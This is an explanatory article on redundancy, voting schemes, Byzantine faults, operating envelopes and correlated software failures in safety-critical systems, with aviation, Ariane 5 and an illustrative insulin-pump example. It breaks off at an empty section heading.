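# Redundancy and State-Dependent Operating Envelopes for Safety-Critical Automated Systems

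## Two ways to stop a wrong automated decision

A safety-critical automated system acts on its own decisions, and a wrong decision can injure or kill people. Examples include aircraft flight controls, railway signalling, nuclear shutdown systems and many medical devices. Designers assume that such a system will eventually make a wrong decision because a sensor drifts, a chip fails or a programmer overlooked a case. They therefore add parts that can block a wrong decision before the system acts on it.

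A designer can use redundancy or an operating envelope to stop a wrong automated decision. With redundancy, several parts of the system work out the decision separately, and a mismatch between them is a warning. An operating envelope defines which actions are allowed in each state, regardless of who or what proposes them.

### Agreement and permission

An aircraft might have two flight computers that each read the pilot's controls and the aircraft's sensors and calculate how far to move the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. A circuit compares the two results and lets the command through if they match within a small tolerance. If one result is two degrees and the other fifteen, the circuit cannot determine which is right, so it disconnects both computers and leaves the pilots in control. Older European certification guidance, JAR-25's *AMJ 25.1309*,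 lists flight control systems among its examples of redundancy.

A railway interlocking stops a wrong decision by checking the track ahead, without computing the route a second time. It holds a signal at red unless the points, the movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another, are in the right position for the train's route. Interlockings were once frames of mechanical levers and are now often computers. They apply the same rule whether a tired signaller or a scheduling program asked for green by mistake.

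A *channel* is a complete path from inputs to a decision that can do the job alone. *Redundancy* means having more channels than the job needs, so that one can fail without harm. The *voter* compares the channels' outputs and passes on one or none. *Diversity* means building the channels differently so that they fail on different inputs. In a *common-cause failure*, one cause makes several channels fail together.

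Official definitions of redundancy differ on whether the means must be independent. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines redundancy as "more than one independent means for accomplishing a given function". The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) requires only means beyond those that would suffice, according to the definitions in IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic safety equipment, titled *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997). Two computers running identical software are therefore redundant under the IEC definition, but under the FAA definition they are redundant only if they are independent. The FAA treats any set of failures that nobody can show to be independent as a single failure. The IEC also uses "channel" more loosely, for part of the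 path such as a pair of sensors, so two "channels" in a data sheet may share everything upstream and downstream.

The *system state* is the set of measured facts about the system and its surroundings on which safety depends, including the system's operating mode. The *operating envelope* is the rule that defines which actions are permitted in each system state. An *interlock* is a device or program that blocks an action unless stated conditions hold. A *run-time monitor* checks a running system against the envelope and intervenes by triggering the *fallback*, a simpler, trusted behaviour that takes over.

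*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, 2024) describes much the same things in different terms, calling a region of safe operation a viability domain and the component that enforces it a guard. Its example is a nuclear plant, where engineers judge the core by a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity and do not need a detailed picture of its inside. The guard can therefore be far simpler than the system it guards, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

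Bloomfield and Rushby treat guards and diverse channels as two remedies for software that engineers cannot assure well enough by itself. A guard suits a task whose result is hard to produce but easy to check. Otherwise, the designer can add a second, independently developed component and compare the results. Bloomfield and Rushby expect both remedies to make the system safer, but they are more cautious about how much confidence diversity justifies, because its benefit in a particular case is very hard to quantify.

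Either safeguard can work exactly as designed and still let a bad decision through. Two flight computers with the same programming mistake will output the same wrong elevator angle, so comparing them will not reveal the error. The interlocking will clear a signal for a train heading to the wrong town, because the points match the signalled route and its rule covers only collisions and derailments.

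### Wrong actions, missing actions and the safe state

An automated system can fail by doing something harmful (a *wrong action*) or by not doing something needed (a *missing action*). The FAA's definition of failure similarly covers both malfunction and loss of function.

An example from IEC's (2022) introductory slides on its standard illustrates the difference. A valve should open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, to keep the vessel from rupturing. If the valve stays shut at 2.6 bar, the action is missing and the vessel may burst. If it opens at normal pressure, the result is a *spurious trip*, a protective intervention when nothing was wrong. Spurious trips are also worth avoiding. Bloomfield and Rushby note in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that an emergency shutdown at a nuclear plant is disruptive and expensive, so plants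 have an intermediate system that tries to keep conditions from getting that far.

Safeguards that prevent wrong actions tend to make a system more likely to do nothing when it should act. The pair of flight computers stops a wrong elevator command by sending no command, which is tolerable only because pilots can take over. An interlock favours inaction even more strongly, because it can block an action but never start one. If every signal on a railway is stuck at red, no train moves, but the railway still satisfies every rule of the interlocking.

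For a railway, that is more a nuisance than a danger, since a stationary train is usually in a *safe state*: a condition the system can enter and stay in, for a stated time, without causing harm. The definition includes a time limit because some systems, such as an aircraft at cruising height, cannot stop and wait. The IEC defines a safe state as the state of the equipment when safety is achieved, but notes that in some situations this state exists only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment, and that the equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before the final one. Pressing a reactor's shutdown button, for example, only starts the process. Bloomfield and Rushby, referring to the Fukushima accident, point out that a complete shutdown can be a complex operation that needs expert operators as well as automatic equipment.

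A designer who writes "on disagreement, stop" also needs to specify how long the system may remain stopped and what happens when that time runs out.

### How engineers state a target

No safeguard works every time, so the designer needs a figure for how often it may fail. In IEC 61508, that figure applies to a safety function, a specific protective job such as opening the valve at 2.6 bar. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. A level applies to the whole function, from sensor through logic to valve, and not to the sensor alone.

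If the function has to act rarely, which the IEC defines as no more than once a year, the measure is the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the function fails when it is needed. If it has to act more often or works continuously, the measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The table below shows the bands that the software company itemis lists for the standard. The last column, from the IEC slides, restates the per-demand figures as the factor by which the function reduces the risk.

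| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

In an example from the IEC, a machine without protection would kill someone about once in 10 years. A safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces this to about once in 800 years. That makes it a SIL 1 function, although a side note on the IEC's slide mistakenly puts it in the SIL 2 band. The pressure valve must cut risk by a factor of 150, so it is allowed to fail about once in 150 demands, which puts it in SIL 2.

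As itemis points out, these numbers apply to random hardware failures, which come from wear and occur at a rate that can be estimated. A mistake in a program or specification is instead what the standard calls a systematic failure. It has a definite cause and goes away only when someone changes the design or the procedure behind it. The IEC slides cite a study of 34 control-system incidents by the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, which traced 44% of the primary causes to the specification and more than 60% to something built into the system before it entered service.

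For this reason each level also prescribes how to develop the system. A committee draft of the standard's third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but it still allows a developer to claim the target figure once the work meets all the requirements. A SIL 3 label on software is therefore more a claim about how people built it than an observed failure rate. The draft also keeps a limit from the 1997 text. A designer may not claim better than 10⁻⁵ per demand, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, for a function carried out by a single safety-related system, because the committee considers this the best that relatively complex equipment can achieve at present.

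The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for its successor. The new edition will matter to anyone who wants to use a machine-learning component (one whose behaviour is learned from data rather than written as rules) in a safety function. The IEC draft divides AI software into three classes. It covers the first, covers the second with extra requirements from another document, and leaves the third outside its software scope.

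In civil aviation, the FAA classifies failure conditions by severity and assigns each class an acceptable probability. Hazardous conditions, which may kill or seriously injure a small number of people, must have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour or less. Catastrophic conditions, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must have one on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less. In addition, no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition, however low its calculated probability. The FAA regards the numbers as guidelines that support engineering judgment, so meeting them provides some evidence for approval but may not be enough.

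The figure of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion hours, has two common explanations that agree only roughly. Bloomfield and Rushby derive it from the rule that a catastrophic failure should not occur in the entire life of all aircraft of one type, which is between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. The International Federation of Airworthiness divides an overall goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. This makes 10⁻⁹ the limit for each failure condition, and the limit for the whole aircraft is 100 times higher. Neither derivation is precise, but the order of magnitude matters most, and it is too small to demonstrate by testing alone.

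### An insulin pump

One example can carry these ideas through a whole design. Every figure in it is invented for illustration, and none is a clinical value.

A person with diabetes wears a pump that delivers insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. A sensor measures the sugar level, and a machine-learning component decides the dose ten times an hour. Too much insulin can kill within hours. Assume that delivery can stop safely for two hours, after which the rising blood sugar becomes harmful, and that the component commands a dangerous dose in 1 of 1,000 decisions.

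An insulin pump can take a wrong action by delivering an overdose, or omit a necessary one by withholding insulin for too long. Stopping the pump is safe for up to two hours. A redundant design would add a second channel that calculates the dose separately, and a voter that allows a dose only when the two results roughly agree. An envelope would check the measured sugar level and the insulin already delivered, and block any dose not permitted in that state, whichever algorithm generated it. In both designs, the simplest response to a problem is to withhold the dose, which starts the two-hour limit.

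At ten decisions an hour, one dangerous command per 1,000 decisions means one every 100 hours, or roughly every four days. The safeguard therefore faces nearly ninety demands a year, so the per-hour column of the table applies. Without protection, the rate of dangerous doses is 10⁻² per hour. Reducing it to 10⁻⁵, the highest rate SIL 1 allows, requires a safeguard that misses no more than one dangerous command in 1,000. The limit is one in 100,000 for 10⁻⁷, the highest rate SIL 3 allows, and one in 10 million for aviation's 10⁻⁹.

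The algorithm's errors depend on the circumstances, although all of the above treats them as independent random events. If it gives a dangerous answer when the wearer has exercised hard after a small meal, for example, it may well give the same answer whenever those circumstances return. A second copy of the same algorithm, reading the same sensor, would then command the same overdose at the same moment.

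## Designing redundant channels and the vote between them

Two copies of the pump's algorithm share all its mistakes. The usual redundancy formulas assume the opposite extreme, that channels fail independently. Real channels usually fall somewhere in between, so the formulas below show roughly the best result a designer can expect.

### Counting votes

Engineers name an arrangement after how many of its channels must signal for the protective action. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, the IEC's pressure valve opens if either channel signals it to. In a two-out-of-two arrangement, both channels must signal, and in a two-out-of-three arrangement, any two of the three are enough.

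Let p be the probability that a channel sends no signal to actuate the valve when the pressure is too high, and s the probability that it sends one when the pressure is normal. Both are small.

With one-out-of-two voting, the valve stays shut in an emergency only if both channels fail, which has probability p². It opens needlessly if either channel gives a false alarm, which has probability almost exactly 2s. With two-out-of-two voting, one failed channel is enough to keep the valve shut in an emergency, so the probability of a dangerous failure is about 2p. The valve opens needlessly only if both channels give false alarms at once, which has probability s².

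Three channels form three pairs (A and B, A and C, B and C), and the two-out-of-three arrangement fails if both channels in any pair fail. That gives about 3p² for dangerous failures and 3s² for spurious trips. The exact figure for dangerous failures is 3p² − 2p³, because adding up the pairs counts a failure of all three channels three times instead of once. The table includes values for p = s = 0.01.

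| Arrangement | Dangerous failure | Spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | p (1 in 100) | s (1 in 100) |
| One-out-of-two | p² (1 in 10,000) | 2s (1 in 50) |
| Two-out-of-two | 2p (1 in 50) | s² (1 in 10,000) |
| Two-out-of-three | 3p² (3 in 10,000) | 3s² (3 in 10,000) |

Adding a second channel makes one kind of failure a hundred times rarer and the other twice as common. The voting rule determines which kind becomes rarer. With three channels, both kinds are rarer than with a single channel, but each is three times as common as in the two-channel arrangement that best prevents it.

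Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, found the same factor for separately written programs. He compared a pair that shuts the plant down on any disagreement with a triple that follows the majority, assuming that faulty programs all fail in the same way. If a tenth of all programs contain a fault, the pair is unsafe in 1% of cases and the triple in about 3%. Majority voting helps only when each channel is more likely to be right than wrong. If half of all programs contain a fault, the pair is unsafe in 25% of cases and the triple in 50%, which is no better than one program chosen at random.

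For the pump, the protective action is to withhold a dose. Suppose three channels each calculate a dangerous dose in 1 of 1,000 decisions, and a voter delivers a dose only if two channels agree on it. An overdose then requires two channels to go wrong together, which has probability 3 × (10⁻³)², or 3 × 10⁻⁶, per decision. At ten decisions an hour, that means one overdose in about 33,000 hours, or just under four years, compared with one every 100 hours for a single channel. The rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour is still three times the maximum for SIL 1.

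A pair of channels that withholds the dose on any disagreement would just reach SIL 1, with 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per decision, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. But it would skip a dose about every 50 hours because one channel made an error. One skipped dose does no harm. If a channel fails permanently, however, the pair withholds every dose, and the wearer is in danger after two hours, whereas a system with three channels would keep dosing.

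These figures are too high because two channels that go wrong in different ways will not agree on a dose. But they also leave out the voter's own failures, which would raise them. Ulbrich, Hoffmann and colleagues point out that triple redundancy leaves the voter as a single point of failure. If the pump's voter passed a bad dose once in 100,000 decisions, it would cause more overdoses than the three channels together. Designers therefore keep the voter very simple or triple it as well. Lecture slides by Jervan (2013) show a tripled voter, in which each of the three voters receives all three channels' outputs.

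### How a voter compares outputs

The simplest voter checks for an exact match. This works well when the channels run the same program on the same inputs in step, because any difference means something has broken and designers don't have to set a tolerance. Channels that read their own sensors or run different programs rarely produce identical numbers. For example, one may calculate a dose of 1.98 units and another 2.01. Jervan calls majority voting meaningless in many practical situations.

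A voter with a tolerance band accepts outputs that lie close enough together. The designer must choose how close, and usually also how long a mismatch must last before the voter reacts. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, explain how Airbus sets both values. The limits must be wide enough that sensor inaccuracy, mechanical tolerances and small timing differences between computers do not disconnect a healthy computer, but tight enough that the aircraft can withstand any error that stays within them. Airbus engineers therefore work out how the largest undetectable error would affect the aircraft's handling and structural loads.

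Tolerance bands can also give ambiguous results with three channels, so the voter needs a rule for these cases. For example, if the doses are 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 units and the tolerance is 0.5, the middle dose is within tolerance of the other two, but those two differ by 0.8.

Mid-value selection avoids the ambiguity by passing on the middle of the three values, and it needs no threshold. If the channels calculate 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 units, the pump delivers 2.1, whereas an average would deliver about 4.4. As long as only one channel has failed, the middle value is either a healthy channel's output or a number between two healthy outputs. However, mid-value selection still produces an output when two channels are wrong, and under any of these rules two wrong sensors can outvote a correct one.

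For this reason, designers often combine mid-value selection with a tolerance band. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, gives the example of radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The 777's flight computers receive three readings and use the middle one, so a single altimeter reading 500 feet at a true height of 200 feet has no effect. If one altimeter has already failed and the other two differ by more than a preset amount, the computers discard both readings and switch the functions that depend on them to a different behaviour.

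### When several answers are right

All these voters assume that healthy channels give nearly the same answer. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that nobody can guarantee this, even for a task that seems to have only one right answer. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write separate programs for the same job and a voter compares the outputs.

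Two correct programs can reach different decisions when each compares a calculated number with a limit. Computers store numbers with a finite number of digits, so programs that do the same calculation in a different order may get results that differ in the last digit. This is normally harmless, but if the results are very close to the limit, one may fall just below it and the other just above it.

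Suppose each of the pump's channels predicts the wearer's blood sugar, and the specification calls for two units of insulin if the prediction is 100 or more and none if it is lower. If one channel predicts 99.99 and another predicts 100.01, the first gives no insulin and the second gives two units. Both have followed the specification, yet the voter finds a large disagreement. Letting the channels treat 99.9 as 100 does not help, because the same disagreement can then occur around 99.9. If the specification has more limits and branches, every channel can produce a different answer even though none has failed.

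*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) describes redundant channels that all run the same program on slightly different inputs. Sensor readings are already imprecise, so they can be shifted slightly, which may avoid the exact conditions that trigger a fault. However, the copies can then fall on opposite sides of a boundary or take different paths through the code, which complicates the vote.

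Some tasks have several right answers even with exact arithmetic. Pullum, in *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications*, considers the lack of a way to handle multiple correct results one of the main limits on the practical use of N-version programming. For example, three route planners in a car approaching a fallen tree might produce three safe plans, one that steers left around it, one that steers right, and one that brakes in a straight line. A voter that looks for a majority finds none. A voter that takes the median of each command separately steers straight ahead and, because two of the three plans don't brake, doesn't brake either, so the car hits the tree. Text is harder still, since two correct answers may not have a sentence in common.

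One remedy is to vote earlier in the calculation. Bishop describes development methods in which the specification fixes cross-check points, where all versions must compare results. The pump's channels could first agree on a predicted sugar level and then each compare that number with 100. But every version then has to calculate the same intermediate results, which leaves the teams less freedom to solve the problem differently. Another remedy is to have one channel propose a plan and the others check whether it is acceptable. A planner that would have gone right can still confirm that going left is safe. This design is close to an operating envelope, because the channels mainly check whether a plan is permitted rather than whether they would have chosen the same one.

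### Channels that send conflicting messages

If each channel does its own voting, the design no longer depends on a single voter, but the channels have to exchange their results. A faulty channel may then send different values to different channels. For example, one receiver may read a weak electrical signal as a 1 while another reads it as a 0.

Suppose two healthy pump channels, A and B, have values on opposite sides of a limit, so A's result is "deliver" and B's is "withhold". A faulty third channel, C, sends "deliver" to A and "withhold" to B. A and B each count a two-to-one majority for their own result and act differently, which the vote was supposed to prevent.

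Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that no voting rule can solve this problem for three channels. They described generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors, and engineers still call such failures Byzantine faults. In their version, one party sends an order to the others. All healthy receivers must act on the same order, and if the sender is healthy, that must be the order it sent.

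The argument compares two situations. In the first, C is healthy and sends "deliver" to both A and B, but B is faulty and tells A that C sent "withhold". Since C is healthy, A must deliver. In the second, C is faulty. It sends "deliver" to A and "withhold" to B, and B correctly reports what it received. A has received the same messages in both situations, so it must deliver in the second as well. By the same reasoning, B must follow whatever C sent it directly, so B withholds. The two healthy channels have acted on different orders, and no rule could have prevented it.

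Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be suspicious of such informal reasoning because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They cite an earlier paper for a rigorous proof.

Three computers cannot cope with one faulty computer, and the limit for larger groups follows from this. Suppose some method let 3f channels cope with f faulty ones. Three computers could then each simulate f of those channels. One faulty computer would corrupt only f simulated channels, which the method can handle, so three computers could cope with one faulty computer. Since that is impossible, coping with f faults takes at least 3f + 1 channels, which means four for one fault and seven for two.

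Four channels are enough to tolerate one faulty channel. The sender gives its value to the three others, each of them passes what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values it now holds. If the sender is healthy, at most one of the three receivers can falsify the value, and the other two copies outvote it. If the sender is faulty, all three receivers are healthy, so they end up with the same three values and reach the same result. This takes nine messages. The general method of Lamport and colleagues needs another round for each additional fault, and with seven channels and two faults it takes 156 messages.

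Approximate agreement has the same requirement. If the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, more than two-thirds of them must still be loyal. This limit holds when a faulty channel can misreport what it received. It disappears if every message carries a signature that nobody else can forge, because a channel then cannot alter another's message without detection. The limit also does not apply to a single trusted voter that receives one output from each channel. Such a voter can mask one fault with three channels.

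Mid-value selection limits the damage from a faulty channel when the two healthy channels hold nearly equal values, because the middle value lies between theirs whatever the faulty channel sends to each of them. A yes-or-no decision has no intermediate value, so conflicting messages do the most harm to decisions such as whether to shut down or switch modes.

### Stopping or carrying on

A system with three channels can usually identify a faulty one, but a system with two cannot. The requirements for the Space Shuttle's computers reflect this difference. According to Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers*, they called for detecting every failure in flight-critical functions while more than two computers were running.

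A system with a safe state can stop when its channels disagree, so two channels are enough. Bishop notes that shutdown systems often use such pairs. An aircraft in flight has to keep operating after a fault. Its designers can run three or more channels and let a vote override the faulty one, or they can build units that switch themselves off when something is wrong and keep others ready to take over. The Boeing 777 relies mainly on voting, and the Airbus family relies mainly on units that switch themselves off.

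### The Boeing 777

The 777 was Boeing's first airliner with fly-by-wire primary controls, in which electrical signals and computers replace most of the cables between the pilots' controls and the surfaces that steer the aircraft. Bartley, who worked at Boeing, describes how a pilot's command reaches these surfaces. Four units of actuator electronics read sensors on the pilots' column, wheel and pedals and put the readings on three shared data buses. Three primary flight computers use these readings to calculate where each surface should be, then send the results back over the buses to the actuator electronics, which move the surfaces.

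Each flight computer contains three computing paths, which Boeing calls lanes, so there are nine lanes in total. All three lanes in a computer calculate the same commands, but only the master lane transmits them. If one lane produces a wrong result, the other two mark it as failed.

The three computers then compare their commands, and for each actuator, every computer sends the middle of the three values, even if another computer calculated it. Each computer has its own voter, so there is no central voter to fail. Bartley writes that this assures identical commands from all three computers. A result by Lamport and colleagues implies that three computers cannot guarantee this for every possible fault. Taking the middle value still keeps any difference between the commands within the gap between the healthy computers' own results.

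Bartley calls the lanes identical, but Flight International reports that each computer has three different sets of microprocessors, bus interfaces and power supplies, and that all lanes perform identical calculations. The two accounts are compatible if Bartley meant the calculations. Using different processors protects the aircraft against a design flaw in one type of chip, but not against a mistake in the control laws (the formulas that turn the pilot's inputs into surface movements), because all nine lanes apply the same laws.

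A flight computer runs normally on two lanes and shuts down when another fails, so stopping all three computers would take at least six individual lane failures, two in each. This margin also lets airlines postpone repairs. Flight International reports that the aircraft may fly indefinitely with one failed lane. Bartley gives limits of ten days with two failed lanes in different computers and one day with one computer out of action.

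If the system loses too much information, such as all airspeed and altitude data, the computers switch to a simpler mode without some of their protective functions. In the most basic mode, the actuator electronics do not use commands from the flight computers. Cables still connect the pilots' controls to two spoiler panels on the wings, and a mechanical control adjusts the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

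### The Airbus computers

The Airbus A320 has five fly-by-wire computers, and one is enough to fly the aircraft safely. Briere and colleagues describe each as two independent computers side by side, with separate processors, memory, power supplies and software. The command side controls the surfaces. The monitor side does its own calculation and compares the results. It also compares where a surface should be with where it is.

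If the difference exceeds the threshold for long enough, relays disconnect the whole computer from the actuators. The computer with the next highest priority takes over almost at once, so nobody needs to find out which side was wrong. It is already running, so the surfaces move with little or no jerk. The system of five computers therefore keeps operating even though each computer is designed to stop on disagreement.

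*Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006) describes the order in which computers take over pitch control on the A340-600. The first primary computer controls pitch. If it fails, control passes to the second primary computer and then to the two secondary computers in turn. Three computers would meet the safety targets, but Airbus added a fourth so that an airline can fly the aircraft with one out of order.

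The monitor side can fail without any visible effect. The computer then keeps working unchecked, and the probability of a dangerous error rises from p² back to p. To limit how long such a hidden failure can last, the computers test themselves whenever the aircraft powers up, which happens at least once a day.

Airbus also made the computers different from each other. On the A320, two computers for the elevators and ailerons came from Thomson-CSF and use a Motorola processor, while three for the spoilers and elevators came from SFENA and Aerospatiale and use an Intel processor. The command and monitor sides also run different software, so the aircraft carries four software packages. On later models, the secondary computers perform fewer functions than the primary ones, and Traverse and colleagues regard them as more robust for that reason.

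The formulas alone would not justify this expense. If each side of a computer failed independently in 1 of 1,000 flights, a computer would switch itself off in 2 of 1,000, and all five would do so in about 3 of 100 trillion. That last figure means little, because a single cause can stop several computers at once, as happened on two flights that Traverse and colleagues report. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose. Both of its elevator-and-aileron computers stopped, because a component in one batch of these computers could not tolerate the specified temperature range. On an A340, an unusual fault in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. In both cases the aircraft still had computers of the other type.

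Airbus has kept the paired design through several generations of processors. The slides *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers* (Yeh, 2016) list three primary and three secondary pairs on both the A380 and the A350. If all six computers on the A350 fail or lose power, a separate backup system with its own electrical generator controls the aircraft.

The pump could use three channels with a voter or two self-checking pairs. Either design would keep delivering insulin after one channel broke, but the pairs need a fourth channel. A single pair that stops when its channels disagree may be enough if the wearer hears an alarm and can reliably inject insulin by hand within two hours. This is harder to assume at night, when the wearer is asleep.

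## Checking whether the channels fail independently

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One supplied data to the main computer while the other ran alongside it as a standby. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.

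The units had identical hardware and software, and the software was inherited from Ariane 4. In each unit, the program tried to convert a number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold values above 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, which built up five times as fast on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4. The conversion failed, and both processors shut down, as their specification required after any such error. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

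The calculation aligned the units before lift-off and had no use in flight. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off only because this had allowed Ariane 4 crews to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but to stay within a limit on the processor's workload, they protected only four. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so no test of the units covered the velocities the rocket would reach.

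The board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's culture of planning only for random hardware failures. If a chip breaks, it makes sense to stop the processor and switch to the spare. Here, the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working. Both ran the same program on the same trajectory, so once the first failed, the second was bound to fail too.

### The beta factor

The beta-factor model is the simplest correction to the redundancy formulas. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from causes that hit every channel at once, and that the rest are independent. If a channel fails with probability p, the shared part is βp and the independent part is (1 − β)p. A two-out-of-three arrangement then fails with probability of about βp + 3((1 − β)p)². This reduces to the old formula when β = 0, while at β = 1, as on Ariane 501, the extra channels don't lower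 the probability of failure.

For the pump's three channels, with p at 1 in 1,000, we calculated 3 × 10⁻⁶ overdoses per decision assuming independence. If 10% of the failures are shared, the shared failures alone contribute 0.1 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁴, and the independent failures add only 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. The pump would then deliver an overdose about every 980 hours, or roughly every six weeks.

A pair that withholds the dose on any disagreement would be three times as safe as the triple if the channels failed independently, but with β at 10% the difference is less than 2%. Adding a fourth or fifth channel would not help much either, because a shared failure defeats all of them. Whatever the voting rule, redundancy cannot reduce the failure rate by more than a factor of 1/β, which is 10 here.

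β is hard to estimate. For hardware, engineers can use records of similar equipment or score a design against a checklist of shared causes, but a new program has no such record. A single number also doesn't show that some situations are more likely than others to make several programs fail together.

### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate, simply because some inputs are harder to handle than others.

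Qualified teams could write many different programs for the same specification. Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the fraction of all these possible programs that fail on x. If most teams forget about exercise after a small meal, θ is high for that situation, while for an ordinary afternoon it may be zero. A randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input with probability E[θ], the average difficulty over the inputs that occur in use.

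Now choose two programs independently. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives E[θ²]. The variance of θ is defined as E[θ²] − E[θ]², so

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the prediction for independent failures. The second is never negative, so on average the programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if θ is the same for every input that can occur, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. Failures are still not independent if difficulty is low but varies between inputs.

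Suppose 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of 0. A single program fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, the same as each of the pump's channels. Two programs fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 expected if they failed independently. If one program has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the other has a 1 in 10 chance of failing instead of 1 in 1,000.

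For a pair, this example matches the beta-factor model with β at 10%. For a voted triple, it gives a higher failure probability than that model. On a hard input, at least two of the three programs fail with probability 3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³, or 0.028, which gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ over all inputs. The probability is higher because a hard input in the Eckhardt–Lee model can make any of the three pairs of channels fail, while a shared cause in the beta-factor model always hits all three channels. The table compares the pump's average time between overdoses under each assumption.

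| Assumption | Pair that withholds on disagreement | Triple with majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 100,000 hours (11 years) | 33,000 hours (just under 4 years) |
| Beta factor of 10% | 990 hours (6 weeks) | 980 hours (6 weeks) |
| Difficulty of 0.1 on 1% of inputs | 1,000 hours (6 weeks) | 360 hours (15 days) |

As before, these figures count any two wrong doses as an overdose, even if the doses differ.

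Even mild variation in difficulty between inputs can greatly increase the number of versions a voted system needs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a program fails on average in 2 of 10,000 cases, and no input causes more than a tenth of all programs to fail. Getting the voted system below one failure in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen under their model. They had to make up the distribution of difficulty because nobody had measured one. They also showed that if some inputs cause more than half of all programs to fail, adding versions makes the system worse on those inputs, because the majority is increasingly likely to be wrong.

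The formula describes an average over many possible pairs of programs. A particular pair may never fail on the same input, but a designer can't assume this just because separate teams wrote the programs.

### Forcing the channels to differ

The Eckhardt–Lee model draws all programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller extended it in 1989 to teams that must work in different ways, for example with different algorithms or development methods. An input that is hard for method A may then be easy for method B. If the two difficulties are θ_A and θ_B, the probability that both programs fail is

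E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike the variance, can be negative. If the same inputs are hard for both methods, the result is like Eckhardt and Lee's. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

In the earlier example, suppose each method has a difficulty of 0.1 on a different 1% of inputs. Each program still fails in 1 of 1,000 cases, but the two never fail together. If the methods share a tenth of their hard inputs, the probability that both programs fail is 10⁻⁵. It falls to 10⁻⁶, the figure for independent failures, if they share only a hundredth.

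Bishop reports that faults in real programs can behave in this way. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for a simple reactor protection system. Researchers later switched individual faults on and off in early versions and counted how often pairs of faults caused failures together. They divided this rate by the rate expected if the faults caused failures independently. Bishop calls the result the dependency factor, and it ranged from far above 1 to far below. Some pairs never caused a joint failure because one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, while the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0.

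Most of the strongly dependent pairs came from problems in the requirements, which all three teams shared. In Bishop's survey, the choice of programming language had little connection with the number of common faults. Giving the teams different specifications might help, but the specifications may then conflict. Littlewood and Miller's result is therefore a reason to choose methods with different weaknesses rather than methods that differ only superficially.

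### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

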